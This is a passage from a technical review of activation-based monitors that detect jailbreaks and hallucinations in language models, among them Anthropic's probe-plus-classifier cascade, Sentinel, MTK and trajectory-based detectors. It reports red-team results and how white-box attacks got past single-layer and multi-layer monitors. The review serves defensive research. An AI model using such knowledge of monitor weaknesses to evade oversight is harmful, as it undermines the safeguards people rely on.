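Much better evidence for reading every layer comes from a system designed for production use. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor that screens conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for jailbreaks seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. At its base is a linear probe that runs on every token of every conversation. For token t, it joins the activations of all layers into one vector ψ(t) and computes a score:

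z(t) = W · ψ(t) + b

During training, the probe averages this score over the latest 16 tokens:

z̄(t) = (z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)) / 16

An odd token therefore can't set off an alarm by itself. Once the probe is running, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token window. This has much the same effect and requires the system to store only one number between tokens.

Training such a probe raises a problem, because the labels describe whole conversations while the probe has to judge each moment as it comes. A conversation labelled harmful might open with a long stretch of ordinary chemistry. If the training penalized every low score in it, the probe would learn to be suspicious of ordinary chemistry. Cunningham and colleagues solve this with a weighted loss:

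loss = Σ a(t) · BCE(y, σ(z̄(t)))

a(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z̄(s)/τ)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a predicted probability far from the label y (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless). The second formula sums over all positions s in the conversation, and τ (set to 1) controls how sharply the weights concentrate on the highest scores.

In a conversation with only three positions and smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the last position determines almost all of the loss. If the conversation is harmful, the loss is only 0.06, even though the probe scored the opening as harmless. An unweighted average would give a loss of 2.7, and training would push the early scores up. If the conversation is harmless, the score of 3 is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is 3.0, compared with 1.0 for an unweighted average. This weighting fits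 how the monitor works in practice, where a single alarm is enough to block the rest of an answer.

Both the smoothing and the weighting reduced the share of attacks that got through, and the two together worked best.

Cunningham and colleagues used this recipe to train probes on different numbers of layers of Claude Sonnet 4. They tested the probes on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards to find its weaknesses. The training data included none of these red-teamers' exchanges. Each probe's threshold was set so that it could refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that used all layers, and a higher share succeeded against every probe that used fewer.

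This is the cleanest result in favour of combining all layers, because the probes combine tokens in the same way and are compared at a realistic threshold. It also comes from a model that people use. But it covers only one model and one kind of harm, and the paper's text doesn't specify which layers the smaller probes kept. A carefully chosen single layer might have come closer to the all-layer probe's performance than the trend suggests. Anthropic trained the probe on about a quarter of the available conversations, and adding more made no difference, so the extra weights of an all-layer probe carried little risk of overfitting. A team with a few hundred labelled examples might not get the same result.

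### From the probe to the whole defence

The probe doesn't refuse requests on its own. When its score passes a threshold, the system sends the conversation to a second classifier, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognize harmful exchanges. The final score mixes the two:

final score = 0.55 · (probe score) + 0.45 · (classifier score)

Many false alarms from the probe are acceptable because a suspicious conversation only gets a closer look at this stage. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not affect users, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations for that closer look, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The system needs about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on everything.

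Combining the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's also catches more attacks than using either alone. Two classifiers that both read the text tend to be wrong about the same conversations. The Haiku classifier's ranking of the attacks agreed more with a second text classifier's than with the probe's, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

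Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Nobody found an attack that worked on all eight. The previous version, a cascade of two text classifiers with no probe, had five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts.

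The vulnerability rate fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, but the counts are so small that this is weak evidence of improvement. The old rate would have produced between one and two vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and the red-teamers found one. The two versions also protected different Claude models. The exercise does show that a defence with an all-layer probe in front can hold up against determined attackers while using very little compute. It does not show whether a single-layer probe in the same position would have done worse. The only evidence on that is the comparison on stored attacks.

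### Layers with different blind spots

Combining layers should help most if each layer misses different things. Liu, He and colleagues tested for this in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026). They trained a small neural network at every layer of several open models to recognize harmful prompts, then disguised the prompts in 16 ways and recorded which layers' networks still detected them. Each disguise evaded detection at some layers but not others. In Qwen3-4B, the early layers' networks caught most prompts with one of the disguises, while the final layers' networks missed most of them. Other disguises mainly reduced detection in the middle layers.

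Their detector, Sentinel, discards layers whose probes perform poorly and ranks the rest by AUROC. It then goes down the list, keeping a layer only if its probe's pattern of hits and misses differs enough from those of the layers already kept. For Llama-3.1-8B, this leaves layers 1, 6, 9, 11 and 20. Sentinel joins their activations and trains a small classifier on the result.

Sentinel's accuracy, averaged over four test sets, was between 0.905 and 0.937 on six language models. These averages somewhat overstate how well it distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. On the set with the most varied sources, its AUROC was only 0.60 to 0.78. Its accuracy there was still about 0.84, but roughly 84% of the prompts in that set are harmful and Sentinel flagged nearly all of them, so a program that flagged everything would have scored the same. The training data may partly explain the low AUROC.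 The harmful examples were descriptions of explicit images and the harmless ones were sentences about cosy home life, so a classifier could separate them largely by topic.

Liu and colleagues don't report how accurate the best single layer would have been on these test sets, but they do compare single-layer and multi-layer monitors under attack. They used an automated search with full access to the detector to get harmful prompts past it. Against a version of Sentinel that read one layer, the search succeeded every time, after 13 steps on average. Against the version that read several layers, it ran for up to 500 steps and its success rate never rose above 58%. The researchers found that changes that lowered the detection signal at one layer often raised it at another, so the search kept undoing its own progress.

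Reading several layers also forces an attacker to fool all of them at once, which is a reason to do it even if the extra layers contain no new evidence about ordinary prompts. But a success rate of 58% is hardly a secure defence, and the paper goes too far in calling such attacks effectively infeasible. It bases this partly on the failure of a second search, which also had to keep the model's activations close to those of a refusal. That requirement makes the attack harder, and a real attacker would have no reason to accept it.

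### When nobody knows the question in advance

Each monitor described so far looks for one thing, so its designers could at least try to find the best layer for it. An activation oracle is a second language model that answers a range of questions, in plain English, about another model's activations, such as whether the text was in English or contained a harmful request. The usual version receives the activations of one layer at a time, but no layer is likely to be the best for every question.

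In preliminary experiments with oracles based on Qwen3-4B, supplying three layers at once raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on seven tasks the oracles weren't trained on, and supplying six raised it by 9 to 11. The extra layers made little difference on the training tasks. The biggest gains came on simple language tasks, such as telling whether a sentence refers to one person or several, where accuracy rose from around 60% to between 80% and 90%. Models may well compute such features in early layers, so an oracle reading a single early layer, which the experiments didn't include, could have done just as well on those tasks.

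## The case for measuring change from layer to layer

A linear probe on joined activations can detect a change between two layers only if the change points in a consistent direction. Some researchers expect errors to show in other properties of the path, such as how far an activation moves between layers or how sharply it turns. A model might reach similar activations by different paths when it recalls a fact and when it invents one. This argument assumes that successive layers work on one answer step by step, which would make the changes between layers informative.

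### Do successive layers refine one guess?

Iterative inference is the hypothesis that a run of neighbouring layers keeps the same features and improves its estimates of them. The idea is older than large language models. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2017) proposed it in *Highway and Residual Networks Learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* for image networks built much like a residual stream, when the usual view was that every layer builds new, more abstract features. Iterative inference would explain why deleting one layer from such a network often does little damage.

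Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2018), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave it a more testable form. If a layer adds a small update f(h) to an activation h, the network's error changes by roughly

f(h) · ∇error(h)

where ∇error(h) is the direction in which the error rises fastest. An update that points against this direction reduces the error. In their image networks updates tended to do so, with the refining concentrated in the higher layers and the early ones doing more to build the features in the first place.

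The residual formula also looks like a standard way to solve a differential equation. To follow a curve that obeys dx/dt = f(x), Euler's method takes short steps:

x(t + Δt) = x(t) + Δt · f(x(t))

With Δt = 1 this is the residual update, so one can picture an activation moving along a curve, with the layers as sample points. The picture is only approximate, because in a transformer f changes at each step, and ordinary training doesn't force the steps to be small or the path to be smooth. Attention also mixes information between tokens, so the curve has to describe the activations of the whole text together.

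Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that layers in the second half of a model contribute much less to the residual stream than those in the first, and that skipping one of them does less harm to later computation. They found no evidence that models use extra depth to chain together more intermediate results. When they fitted linear maps from a shallow model's activations to a deeper model's, layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads the same work over more layers. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta and colleagues read predictions out of the middle layers and found that models guess first and then refine. Early predictions tend to be common words, which later layers often replace with words that fit the context.

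Small adjustments in late layers fit the iterative view fairly well, but swapping one word for another is a bigger change than improving an estimate. Neither study was designed to test whether wrong answers develop differently from right ones, and a model could refine both equally smoothly.

Cherukuri and Varshney (2026), in *Hallucination Basins*, do make a prediction about wrong answers. They average a model's activations over about 1,000 prompts with almost no content, such as "The" or "Hello", to get a reference point at each layer. If the layers in some region pull activations towards these points, shrinking the distance by a factor α each time, an activation that starts at distance r is at most α^k · r away after k layers. With α = 0.8, at most 11% of the distance remains after ten layers, and little in the activation still depends on the prompt. This result follows if the layers do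 contract in this way, but that assumption needs evidence. In their experiments, the separation between factual and hallucinated paths could be fairly clear for short factual questions, but the paths often overlapped for summaries and for questions about common misconceptions. There may therefore be no single shape that marks a hallucination.

### Measuring a path

If d(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) is a token's displacement, the step length is ‖d(l)‖, and the arc length is the sum of the step lengths from the first layer to the last. The angle θ between two successive steps measures how sharply the path turns:

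cos θ = d(l) · d(l+1) / (‖d(l)‖ ‖d(l+1)‖)

Take two paths through a toy model whose activations have only two numbers:

- Path A: (1, 0), (1, 1), (3, 1), (3, 2)
- Path B: (1, 0), (5/3, 2/3), (7/3, 4/3), (3, 2)

Path A has steps of length 1, 2 and 1, for an arc length of 4, and makes two right-angle turns. Path B goes straight from start to finish in three equal steps, for an arc length of 2.83. A probe on the last layer receives (3, 2) for both paths, so it cannot distinguish them.

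A probe on either middle layer could tell the paths apart, however, because they differ there. The example shows that the final layer can lose information about the path that led to it, and probing a single better-chosen layer might be enough to recover that information.

Step length is more likely to add new information when the direction of the step varies. Suppose that at some layer the activations move by 2 for invented answers and by 1 for honest ones, in evenly scattered directions. The average displacement is zero in both groups, so a linear probe can't use it to tell them apart, while step length separates them perfectly. A neural network trained on the joined activations could learn to compute the length, but it would need many more examples. However, step length discards direction, which ordinary probes rely on.

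### Chain-of-Embedding

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, turned path geometry into a detector that needs no labels and no training. (They are not the team that chose layers by intrinsic dimension.) The method averages the activations of all the answer's tokens at each layer, which leaves one vector per layer, and takes two measurements between neighbouring layers:

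M(l) = ‖h(l+1) − h(l)‖

A(l) = the angle between h(l) and h(l+1)

M is the step length, and A is the angle between two successive activations as seen from the origin. A is easy to mistake for the turning angle θ, but path B never turns and still has A values of 22°, 8° and 4°.

In a first look at Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on questions about mathematics, theorems, general knowledge and reading comprehension, correct answers tended to have longer paths and smaller angles. These figures are relative, since Wang and colleagues divided each step by the straight-line distance from the first state to the last, and each angle by the angle between those two states. Their first score combines the two:

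CoE-R = average over layers of [ M(l) / M(total) − A(l) / A(total) ]

The second score, CoE-C, draws an arrow for each step, with length M(l) and angle A(l), adds the arrows together, and divides the length of the result by the number of steps. It is meant to stop one extreme value from swamping the rest. For both scores, higher means more likely to be correct. On the two toy paths they come out as follows:

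| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Average step length | 1.33 | 0.94 |
| Angles between successive activations | 45°, 27°, 15° | 22°, 8°, 4° |
| CoE-R | −0.39 | 0 |
| CoE-C | 1.31 | 0.93 |

CoE-R ranks path B above path A, and CoE-C does the reverse because it is nearly the average step length and, unlike CoE-R, is not divided by the total distance. CoE-C is slightly lower than that average when the angles differ from layer to layer, but not when they are all equally large.

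The disagreement isn't confined to toy examples. Ding, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *D2HScore*, ran both scores as baselines for a detector of their own. These are their AUROCs on Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions, beside the entropy of the model's output probabilities, a common measure of uncertainty that needs no activations:

| Model | CoE-R | CoE-C | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
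| Llama 2 7B | 0.601 | 0.426 | 0.435 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.774 | 0.698 | 0.644 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 0.547 | 0.551 | 0.461 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Llama 8B | 0.619 | 0.947 | 0.933 |

CoE-R beats output entropy on three of the four models and does much worse on the fourth. CoE-C is slightly worse than guessing on one model and excellent on another, where output entropy is also excellent. The model on which both are excellent writes long chains of reasoning, and Ding and colleagues cut every answer off at 1,024 tokens, so I suspect some of the easy cases are unfinished answers. Without labels, an operator could not tell which score to trust on a new model.

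When labels are available, an ordinary probe looks like a better choice than Chain-of-Embedding. In *Beyond Scalars*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Chain-of-Embedding on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B with six sets of questions. Its AUROC ranged from 0.500 to 0.647, while a logistic-regression probe trained on labelled answers scored between 0.710 and 0.844. Only the probe had labels, so the gap can't be attributed to the choice of method alone. Chain-of-Embedding was designed for settings without labels and is best seen as a fallback for them.

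### The ICR Probe

Chain-of-Embedding measures the size of each layer's update. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure what caused the update. Part of it comes from attention and part from the feed-forward network, which many researchers think supplies facts stored in the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues check whether the update points towards the tokens that received the most attention. They argue that comparing the sizes of the two contributions would be misleading, because the feed-forward network acts after attention and may only amplify what attention brought in.

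For token i at one layer, with update d(i), the method first computes a number for every token j in the text:

p(j) = d(i) · h(j) / ‖h(i)‖

This is large when the update points the same way as token j's activation. (The text describes p as the length of a projection onto h(j), which would require dividing by ‖h(j)‖ instead.) A softmax converts these numbers into shares that add up to 1. Another softmax does the same for the attention scores, averaged over all attention heads. The method keeps the 20 tokens with the most attention and compares the two sets of shares, P and Q, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

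ICR = ½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)

R is the average of P and Q, and KL(P‖R) = Σ P log(P/R) measures how far P is from R. Suppose there are only two tokens, and attention gives them shares of 0.8 and 0.2. If the update also gives them 0.8 and 0.2, the ICR score is 0. If it gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.28 out of a maximum of 1, using base-2 logarithms.

Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as an update driven by attention and a high score as one driven by the feed-forward network. This interpretation is less reliable than the score itself. Attention passes a token's activation through learned matrices rather than copying it unchanged, so an update that comes entirely from attention can point away from every h(j) and get a high score.

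The detector doesn't depend on the interpretation. It averages the scores over the answer's tokens, which leaves one number per layer, and a small neural network with about 16,000 parameters learns to recognize hallucinations from those numbers. The main rival in the experiments is SAPLMA, a neural network with 110,000 parameters that reads the activations of a chosen layer. Each dataset supplied 10,000 examples, 80% of them for training. In each cell below, the ICR Probe's AUROC comes first and SAPLMA's second:

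| Model | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.844 / 0.810 | 0.814 / 0.718 | 0.841 / 0.819 | 0.800 / 0.775 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.800 / 0.780 | 0.746 / 0.693 | 0.792 / 0.775 | 0.768 / 0.823 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.760 / 0.724 | 0.763 / 0.711 | 0.798 / 0.770 | 0.733 / 0.765 |

The ICR Probe wins ten of the twelve comparisons and loses on TriviaQA for two models. Its average lead over all twelve is 0.025, which is impressive for a probe that uses a few dozen numbers instead of thousands. But the ICR Probe also averages over the whole answer and uses the attention scores, while SAPLMA depends on selected tokens as well as a selected layer. The gain could come from any of these differences.

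In the paper's ablations, replacing the attention scores with equal shares on Gemma 2 lowered the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the signal comes from the updates and activations. Removing the middle third of the layers hurt performance most on three datasets, and removing the last third hurt it most on HaluEval. Also on HaluEval, the untrained ICR score at layer 11 of Qwen2.5 had an AUROC of 0.769 by itself, compared with 0.800 for the trained probe on all layers, so a single update seems to hold much of what the probe uses.

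### Manifold Trajectory Kinetics

The best-developed jailbreak detector of this type comes from another group, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They start from the observation that a successful jailbreak prompt should resemble other harmful requests when it enters the model, yet the model ends up treating it like a harmless one. At some layer in between, the prompt's representation should become more like those of harmless requests than those of harmful ones.

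To detect this, the method (MTK for short) stores the activation of the last token at every layer for 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. When a new prompt arrives, MTK ranks all the stored prompts at each layer by their distance from it, closest first. If the four closest prompts are harmful and the fifth is harmless, the nearest harmless prompt has rank 5. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts, so the lowest possible value is 5.5.

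Each prompt thus gets 32 ranks in a model with 32 layers. An isolation forest, trained only on the ranks of harmless prompts, flags prompts with unusual ranks. It repeatedly splits the data at random, and a prompt that ends up alone after only a few splits is probably an outlier. MTK needs no examples of jailbreaks, which matters because new ones keep appearing.

Zhang and colleagues tested MTK on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak. Its mean AUROC was 0.940, and it did best in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. SelfDefend, the strongest competitor overall, averaged about 0.85 with the help of a second language model. Against GCG, an attack that appends an optimized string of text to the request, MTK compares with two other activation monitors like this:

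| Recall at a false-positive rate of | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| HiddenDetect | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| HSF | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.31 |

HSF reads the last layer, and HiddenDetect compares activations at selected layers with a direction associated with refusals. MTK clearly outperforms both, though at the strictest setting it still misses four attacks in five. Attackers who knew how the detector worked got past MTK and obtained a harmful answer 17% of the time on Llama 2 and 13% on Vicuna, compared with averages of 60% and 88% for four other detectors. Ranks change in jumps, so these attackers had to optimize a smooth substitute, and a better substitute might make the attacks more successful. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may turn up.

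Harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to make a bomb-shaped cake, triggered MTK only 2% of the time. MTK has an advantage here because its bank includes 200 questions from the same benchmark. When the researchers added such questions to the other detectors' training data, false alarms mostly fell, but the detectors usually also caught fewer attacks. The bank and the test jailbreaks also share a source of harmful requests, although that doesn't seem to explain the results. With harmful prompts from a different collection and harmless ones from the Dolly dataset, the AUROC on Llama 2 was still 0.929.

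This may not be evidence for measuring change, because MTK never subtracts one layer from the next. It records a rank at each layer, and an isolation forest treats the 32 ranks as an unordered list, so shuffling the layers in the same way for every prompt would make no systematic difference. The detector can flag a prompt that is near harmful neighbours in the middle layers and harmless ones in the top layers, but only as an unusual combination of ranks. In the layer experiments, the upper half of the model did better than the lower half, and all the layers together did best. Those experiments don't show how well ranks from one good layer would do, because they compare halves of the model.

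### Paths that run over tokens

Several detectors with similar names and descriptions measure something else. D²HScore, from Ding and colleagues, adds two quantities, dispersion and drift, which both tend to be lower for hallucinations. Dispersion is the average distance of an answer's tokens from their centre within each layer, so it doesn't measure change between layers. Drift does measure this change, as the average distance between neighbouring layers. On Belebele, the AUROC for Llama 2 7B was 0.716 with drift alone, 0.643 with dispersion alone, and 0.722 with both. For the distilled Llama model, it was 0.948 with drift, 0.961 with dispersion, and 0.985 with both.

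Even drift can partly reflect a change in which tokens are measured. At each layer, it averages the representations of only the tokens that receive the most attention from the answer's last token, and those tokens can differ between layers. If the average covers "Sydney" at layer 10 and "capital" at layer 11, the drift is large even if neither token's representation has changed.

D-Score, from Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026), in *D-Score*, stays at one layer throughout. Its "hidden trajectory" is the series of activations from the first token to the last, and the score counts how many directions this series spreads into. More precisely, it arranges the activations as the columns of a matrix and counts the singular values σ that satisfy

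σ(largest) / σ ≤ τ

for a chosen limit τ. A higher count suggests a hallucination, on the theory that a model processing a false claim also represents evidence against it. The AUROC was 0.63 to 0.67 on one benchmark and 0.57 to 0.62 on another, at whichever layer worked best. Whatever one makes of those figures, they don't bear on depth. The same goes for TRACED, the method that Jiang and colleagues propose, which follows the final layer from token to token and combines distance travelled with curvature.

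### Tokens, length and scale

Subtracting one layer's activation from the next cancels the embedding, which is part of both. This supports the argument by Damirchi and colleagues that changes depend less on which words are present. But what a layer adds still depends on the token it is processing, so a large change between layers can simply reflect which token that is. The ICR Probe's scores for individual tokens show this dependence. In three published examples, the probe gave the line break at the end of the answer a probability of 0.98 or 0.99 of being correct, although two of the answers were wrong.

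Answer length is a subtler problem, because averaging over tokens shortens the steps. Suppose every token moves by 1 between two layers, each at right angles to the others. The average of T such moves has length 1/√T, which is 0.5 for an answer of four tokens and 0.1 for an answer of a hundred. Real tokens share some of their movement, so the effect will be weaker, but a score based on raw step lengths can still fall just because an answer is long. If a model's wrong answers are long, as Llama-3.1-8B's sometimes are, the score will appear to detect hallucinations. CoE-R is partly protected because the total distance shrinks along with the steps, but CoE-C and drift don't have this protection.

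Layer normalization creates another difficulty because it rescales activations. Doubling an activation hardly affects what the next layer computes, but it can greatly change the distance between the two layers' activations. Activations also tend to grow in later layers, which gives those layers more weight in any sum of raw step lengths.

The detectors differ a good deal in how they deal with this:

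| Detector | What the path runs over | Control for scale | Control for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoE-R | Layers | Divides by total distance and angle | Partial, through the same division |
| CoE-C | Layers | None | Averages over tokens, which shortens steps |
| ICR Probe | Layers | Compares shares | Averages scores over tokens, uses 20 tokens for each |
| MTK | Layers | Uses ranks | Reads only the last token |
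| D²HScore (drift) | Layers, with changing tokens | None within an answer | Averages over selected tokens |
| D-Score | Tokens | Uses ratios | None |
| TRACED | Tokens | Weights directions by their effect on the output | Divides by the number of tokens |

Dividing by length can introduce the length bias it is meant to remove. TRACED divides the straight-line distance between the first and last tokens' activations by the number of tokens. That distance doesn't necessarily keep growing as an answer gets longer, so long answers will tend to get low values. Jiang and colleagues interpret low values as a sign of stalled reasoning, but the values may be low partly because the chain of reasoning is long. MTK avoids averaging, but length may still affect its results because the last token's activations depend on the whole prompt and the harmless test prompts were not matched to the jailbreaks in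 length.

Difficulty could also produce a false signal if hard questions both lengthen the path and cause more errors. *The Geometry of Reasoning* (2026) addresses this with a detector that measures how activations change from layer to layer, and how that change itself changes, then adjusts the result for the model's uncertainty about the question. Comparing right and wrong answers with about the same number of tokens would test whether text length explains the signal. Raimondi and colleagues warn that D-Score can never exceed the number of tokens in the text, and they list results broken down by length as future work.

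## The case for measuring where predictions settle

Step lengths are hard to compare across layers because activations grow with depth, but probabilities are on the same scale at every layer. A monitor can convert a token's activation at each layer into a provisional prediction of the next token, then find the layer where that prediction stops changing. If a model asked for Australia's capital is still switching between Canberra and Sydney just before the last layer, its answer may be a guess, or something in the prompt may have displaced an answer it had already reached.

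Converting a layer's activation into a next-word prediction discards most of the information in the activation. For example, a sign that the whole conversation is an attack is lost unless it changes the predicted word. But the prediction requires no labels, and a person can understand it.

### The logit lens

A blogger known as nostalgebraist proposed the logit lens in 2020. It applies the model's usual output step, layer normalization followed by the unembedding matrix W, to the residual stream after an earlier layer l:

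scores(l) = LayerNorm(h(l)) · W

A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. This amounts to skipping every layer above l, and it requires one extra multiplication by a large matrix per layer.

The lens's weak point is that the unembedding is suited to activations in the format of the last layer, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. GPT-2's middle layers are close enough to that format for the lens to work reasonably well, but it fails badly in other models. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the lens's top token in BLOOM and OPT 125M was often the input token, at more than half of the layers.

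These failures have two causes. The first is that later layers may add roughly the same vector to every activation, whatever the text, and the unembedding works properly only once that vector has been added. Suppose that the first number in a toy activation is the score for Canberra and the second is the score for Sydney. At an early layer the activation is (1, 3), and the later layers always add about (4, 0). The model ends with scores of about (5, 3) and answers Canberra, but the lens reads the early activation as Sydney. It would underrate Canberra by about the same amount on every prompt. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, Belrose and colleagues found that the lens's average prediction over many texts differed from the model's own average by around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the average final predictions of a small Pythia model and one 75 times its size differ by 0.0068 bits.

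The second reason is that the directions along which activations vary drift gradually with depth. In many models, a few coordinates also have enormous values at some layers but not at others. A direction that makes "Canberra" more likely at the last layer might mean something else at layer 5.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues fix both problems by giving each layer a small translator, a matrix A(l) and a vector b(l):

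scores(l) = LayerNorm(A(l) · h(l) + b(l)) · W

The vector supplies what the later layers usually add, which in the toy example is (4, 0), and the matrix maps the directions of layer l onto those of the last layer. Training leaves the model itself unchanged and adjusts only the translators, to minimize

KL(final prediction ‖ lens prediction)

The model's own output serves as the target, so the tuned lens needs no labels for truth or harm either.

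A translator trained to match the final output could learn to forecast what the later layers will do. Its prediction at layer 5 would then show what can be foreseen from that layer, not what the model has already computed there. Belrose and colleagues partly checked this by erasing directions from the activations. At layer 18 of a small Pythia model, the directions whose erasure most changed the lens's predictions also tended to be those whose erasure most changed the model's output, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The lens evidently uses information that the model also uses, but it may still reach an answer at an earlier layer than the model does.

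### Settling depth

A token's settling depth is the first layer after which the top prediction no longer changes. If the top predictions over six layers are A, B, C, C, C, C, the settling depth is 3, or 50% of the way up. A sequence of C, B, C, C, C, C also settles at layer 3, because the prediction changes to B at layer 2 before returning to C.

This definition ignores how confident the prediction is. A version based on distance compares the whole distribution p(l) at each layer with the final one, p(L), using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the same measure that the ICR Probe applies to attention:

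D(l) = JS(p(l), p(L))

The token settles at the first layer from which D stays at or below a threshold g. Here are probabilities that fit the six-layer example, with distances in base-2 logarithms:

| Layer | Top token | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Distance D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 2 | B | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 3 | C | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 4 | C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
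| 5 | C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 6 | C | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0 |

With g = 0.1 the token settles at layer 4, one layer later than under the top-token rule. With g = 0.5 it settles at layer 2, where the top prediction is still B. So a loose threshold can count a prediction as settled before the right token is the top prediction.

Some recent methods measure how spread out each layer's prediction is instead of how far it is from the final one. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) defines a "collapse depth", the first layer at which the entropy of the logit-lens prediction falls below a limit. To link this to settling, the paper proves that if the prediction is stable after some layer and its entropy is below the limit there, the collapse depth is no later than that layer. But it can be much earlier. If the logit lens gives Sydney a probability near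 1 at layer 10, and gives Canberra the same probability from layer 20 on, the collapse depth is at most 10, even though the prediction doesn't settle until layer 20.

*TriLens* (2026), a hallucination detector, records the same entropy at three places in every layer: the residual stream, the vector added by attention, and the vector added by the feed-forward network. A 32-layer model yields 96 numbers per token. Entropy doesn't show which token a layer favours, so a switch from one confident answer to another goes undetected unless entropy rises in between. The lens may also be less reliable on the added vectors, since the unembedding never receives one of them alone in normal use.

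### Early exit and overthinking

Interest in where predictions settle began with attempts to save computation. If a network's prediction is final halfway through its layers, the remaining layers are unnecessary, and an early-exit system skips them. But confirming that a prediction has settled requires running those layers, so the system has to estimate whether it has, usually from how confident the current prediction is.

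*Shallow-Deep Networks* (Kaya, Hong and Dumitras, 2018) reports a result more relevant to monitoring. Kaya and colleagues attached six small classifiers at different depths to image-recognition networks. One network, VGG-16, misclassified 41% of the test images in a task with 200 classes. For 16% of all test images, the final answer was wrong but at least one of the earlier classifiers was right. They call this overthinking, and it accounted for up to half of the errors across their networks and datasets. That count is generous, because it includes every error where any of the six classifiers was right, even by chance. But in some cases the pattern is unlikely to be luck. When they trained VGG-16 with a hidden backdoor that made it label almost any image containing a small white square as a dog, the fourth classifier was still right on 87% of the altered images, while the final output was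 right on 12%.

They also built what may be the first monitor of this kind, a confusion score that adds up how far each internal prediction is from the final one:

confusion = Σ ‖p(final) − p(i)‖

The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. Only 5.5% of VGG-16's errors had a lower confusion score than its average correct answer, while 24% of its errors had a higher final confidence than the average correct answer. The internal predictions were therefore a better warning of errors than the output alone.

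In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) used settling depth, which they called prediction depth, to measure how difficult an example is. At each layer of an image network, they classified an image by a vote among its 30 nearest neighbours in the training set. They then recorded the earliest layer from which the vote always agreed with the network's final answer. Clear images settled earlier than confusing ones. Images that settled early were also more likely to be classified correctly, a pattern that would be useful for monitoring.

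For language models, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, showed how much there is to save. They gave an eight-layer model that summarizes news articles a perfect exit rule, which stopped at the first layer whose top token matched the full model's. It needed 1.53 layers per token on average, and the quality of the summaries barely changed. They had trained this model to predict from every layer, however, so ordinary models probably don't settle that early. Their practical system, CALM, has no such oracle and relies on confidence scores, with a threshold chosen to guarantee that

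P( average difference between early and full output ≤ δ ) ≥ 1 − ε

This formula does not depend on whether the output is true. If the full model writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia, CALM works as intended when it writes the same thing sooner. Schuster and colleagues offer a second guarantee based on reference answers, but it limits only the errors that early exit adds to those the full model already makes.

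### How a falsehood can settle early

Early exit needs a prediction to be stable, while a monitor needs it to be true or safe. Suppose two six-layer models complete the sentence "The capital of Australia is":

| Layer | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | the |
| 2 | Sydney | Sydney |
| 3 | Sydney | Sydney |
| 4 | Sydney | Sydney |
| 5 | Sydney | Canberra |
| 6 | Sydney | Canberra |

Model 1 settles on a wrong answer at layer 2, while Model 2 settles on the right answer at layer 5 because its late layers replaced a common association with the fact. A monitor that treats late settling as a warning sign would flag the right answer and miss the wrong one.

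Baldock and colleagues found real cases like Model 1. One group of images "looks like a different class". For example, their network mistook birds in flight against a blue sky for aeroplanes. Its predictions for new images of this kind settle early and are nearly always wrong. Popular misconceptions could well be the equivalent in text. The same worry applies to jailbreaks, because once a model has begun to comply with a harmful request, many of the words that follow may be as predictable as those in any other set of instructions.

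Measuring where predictions settle can therefore reveal a fault only when earlier layers support one answer and later layers support another. This might happen when a prompt pushes a model away from an answer it would otherwise give.

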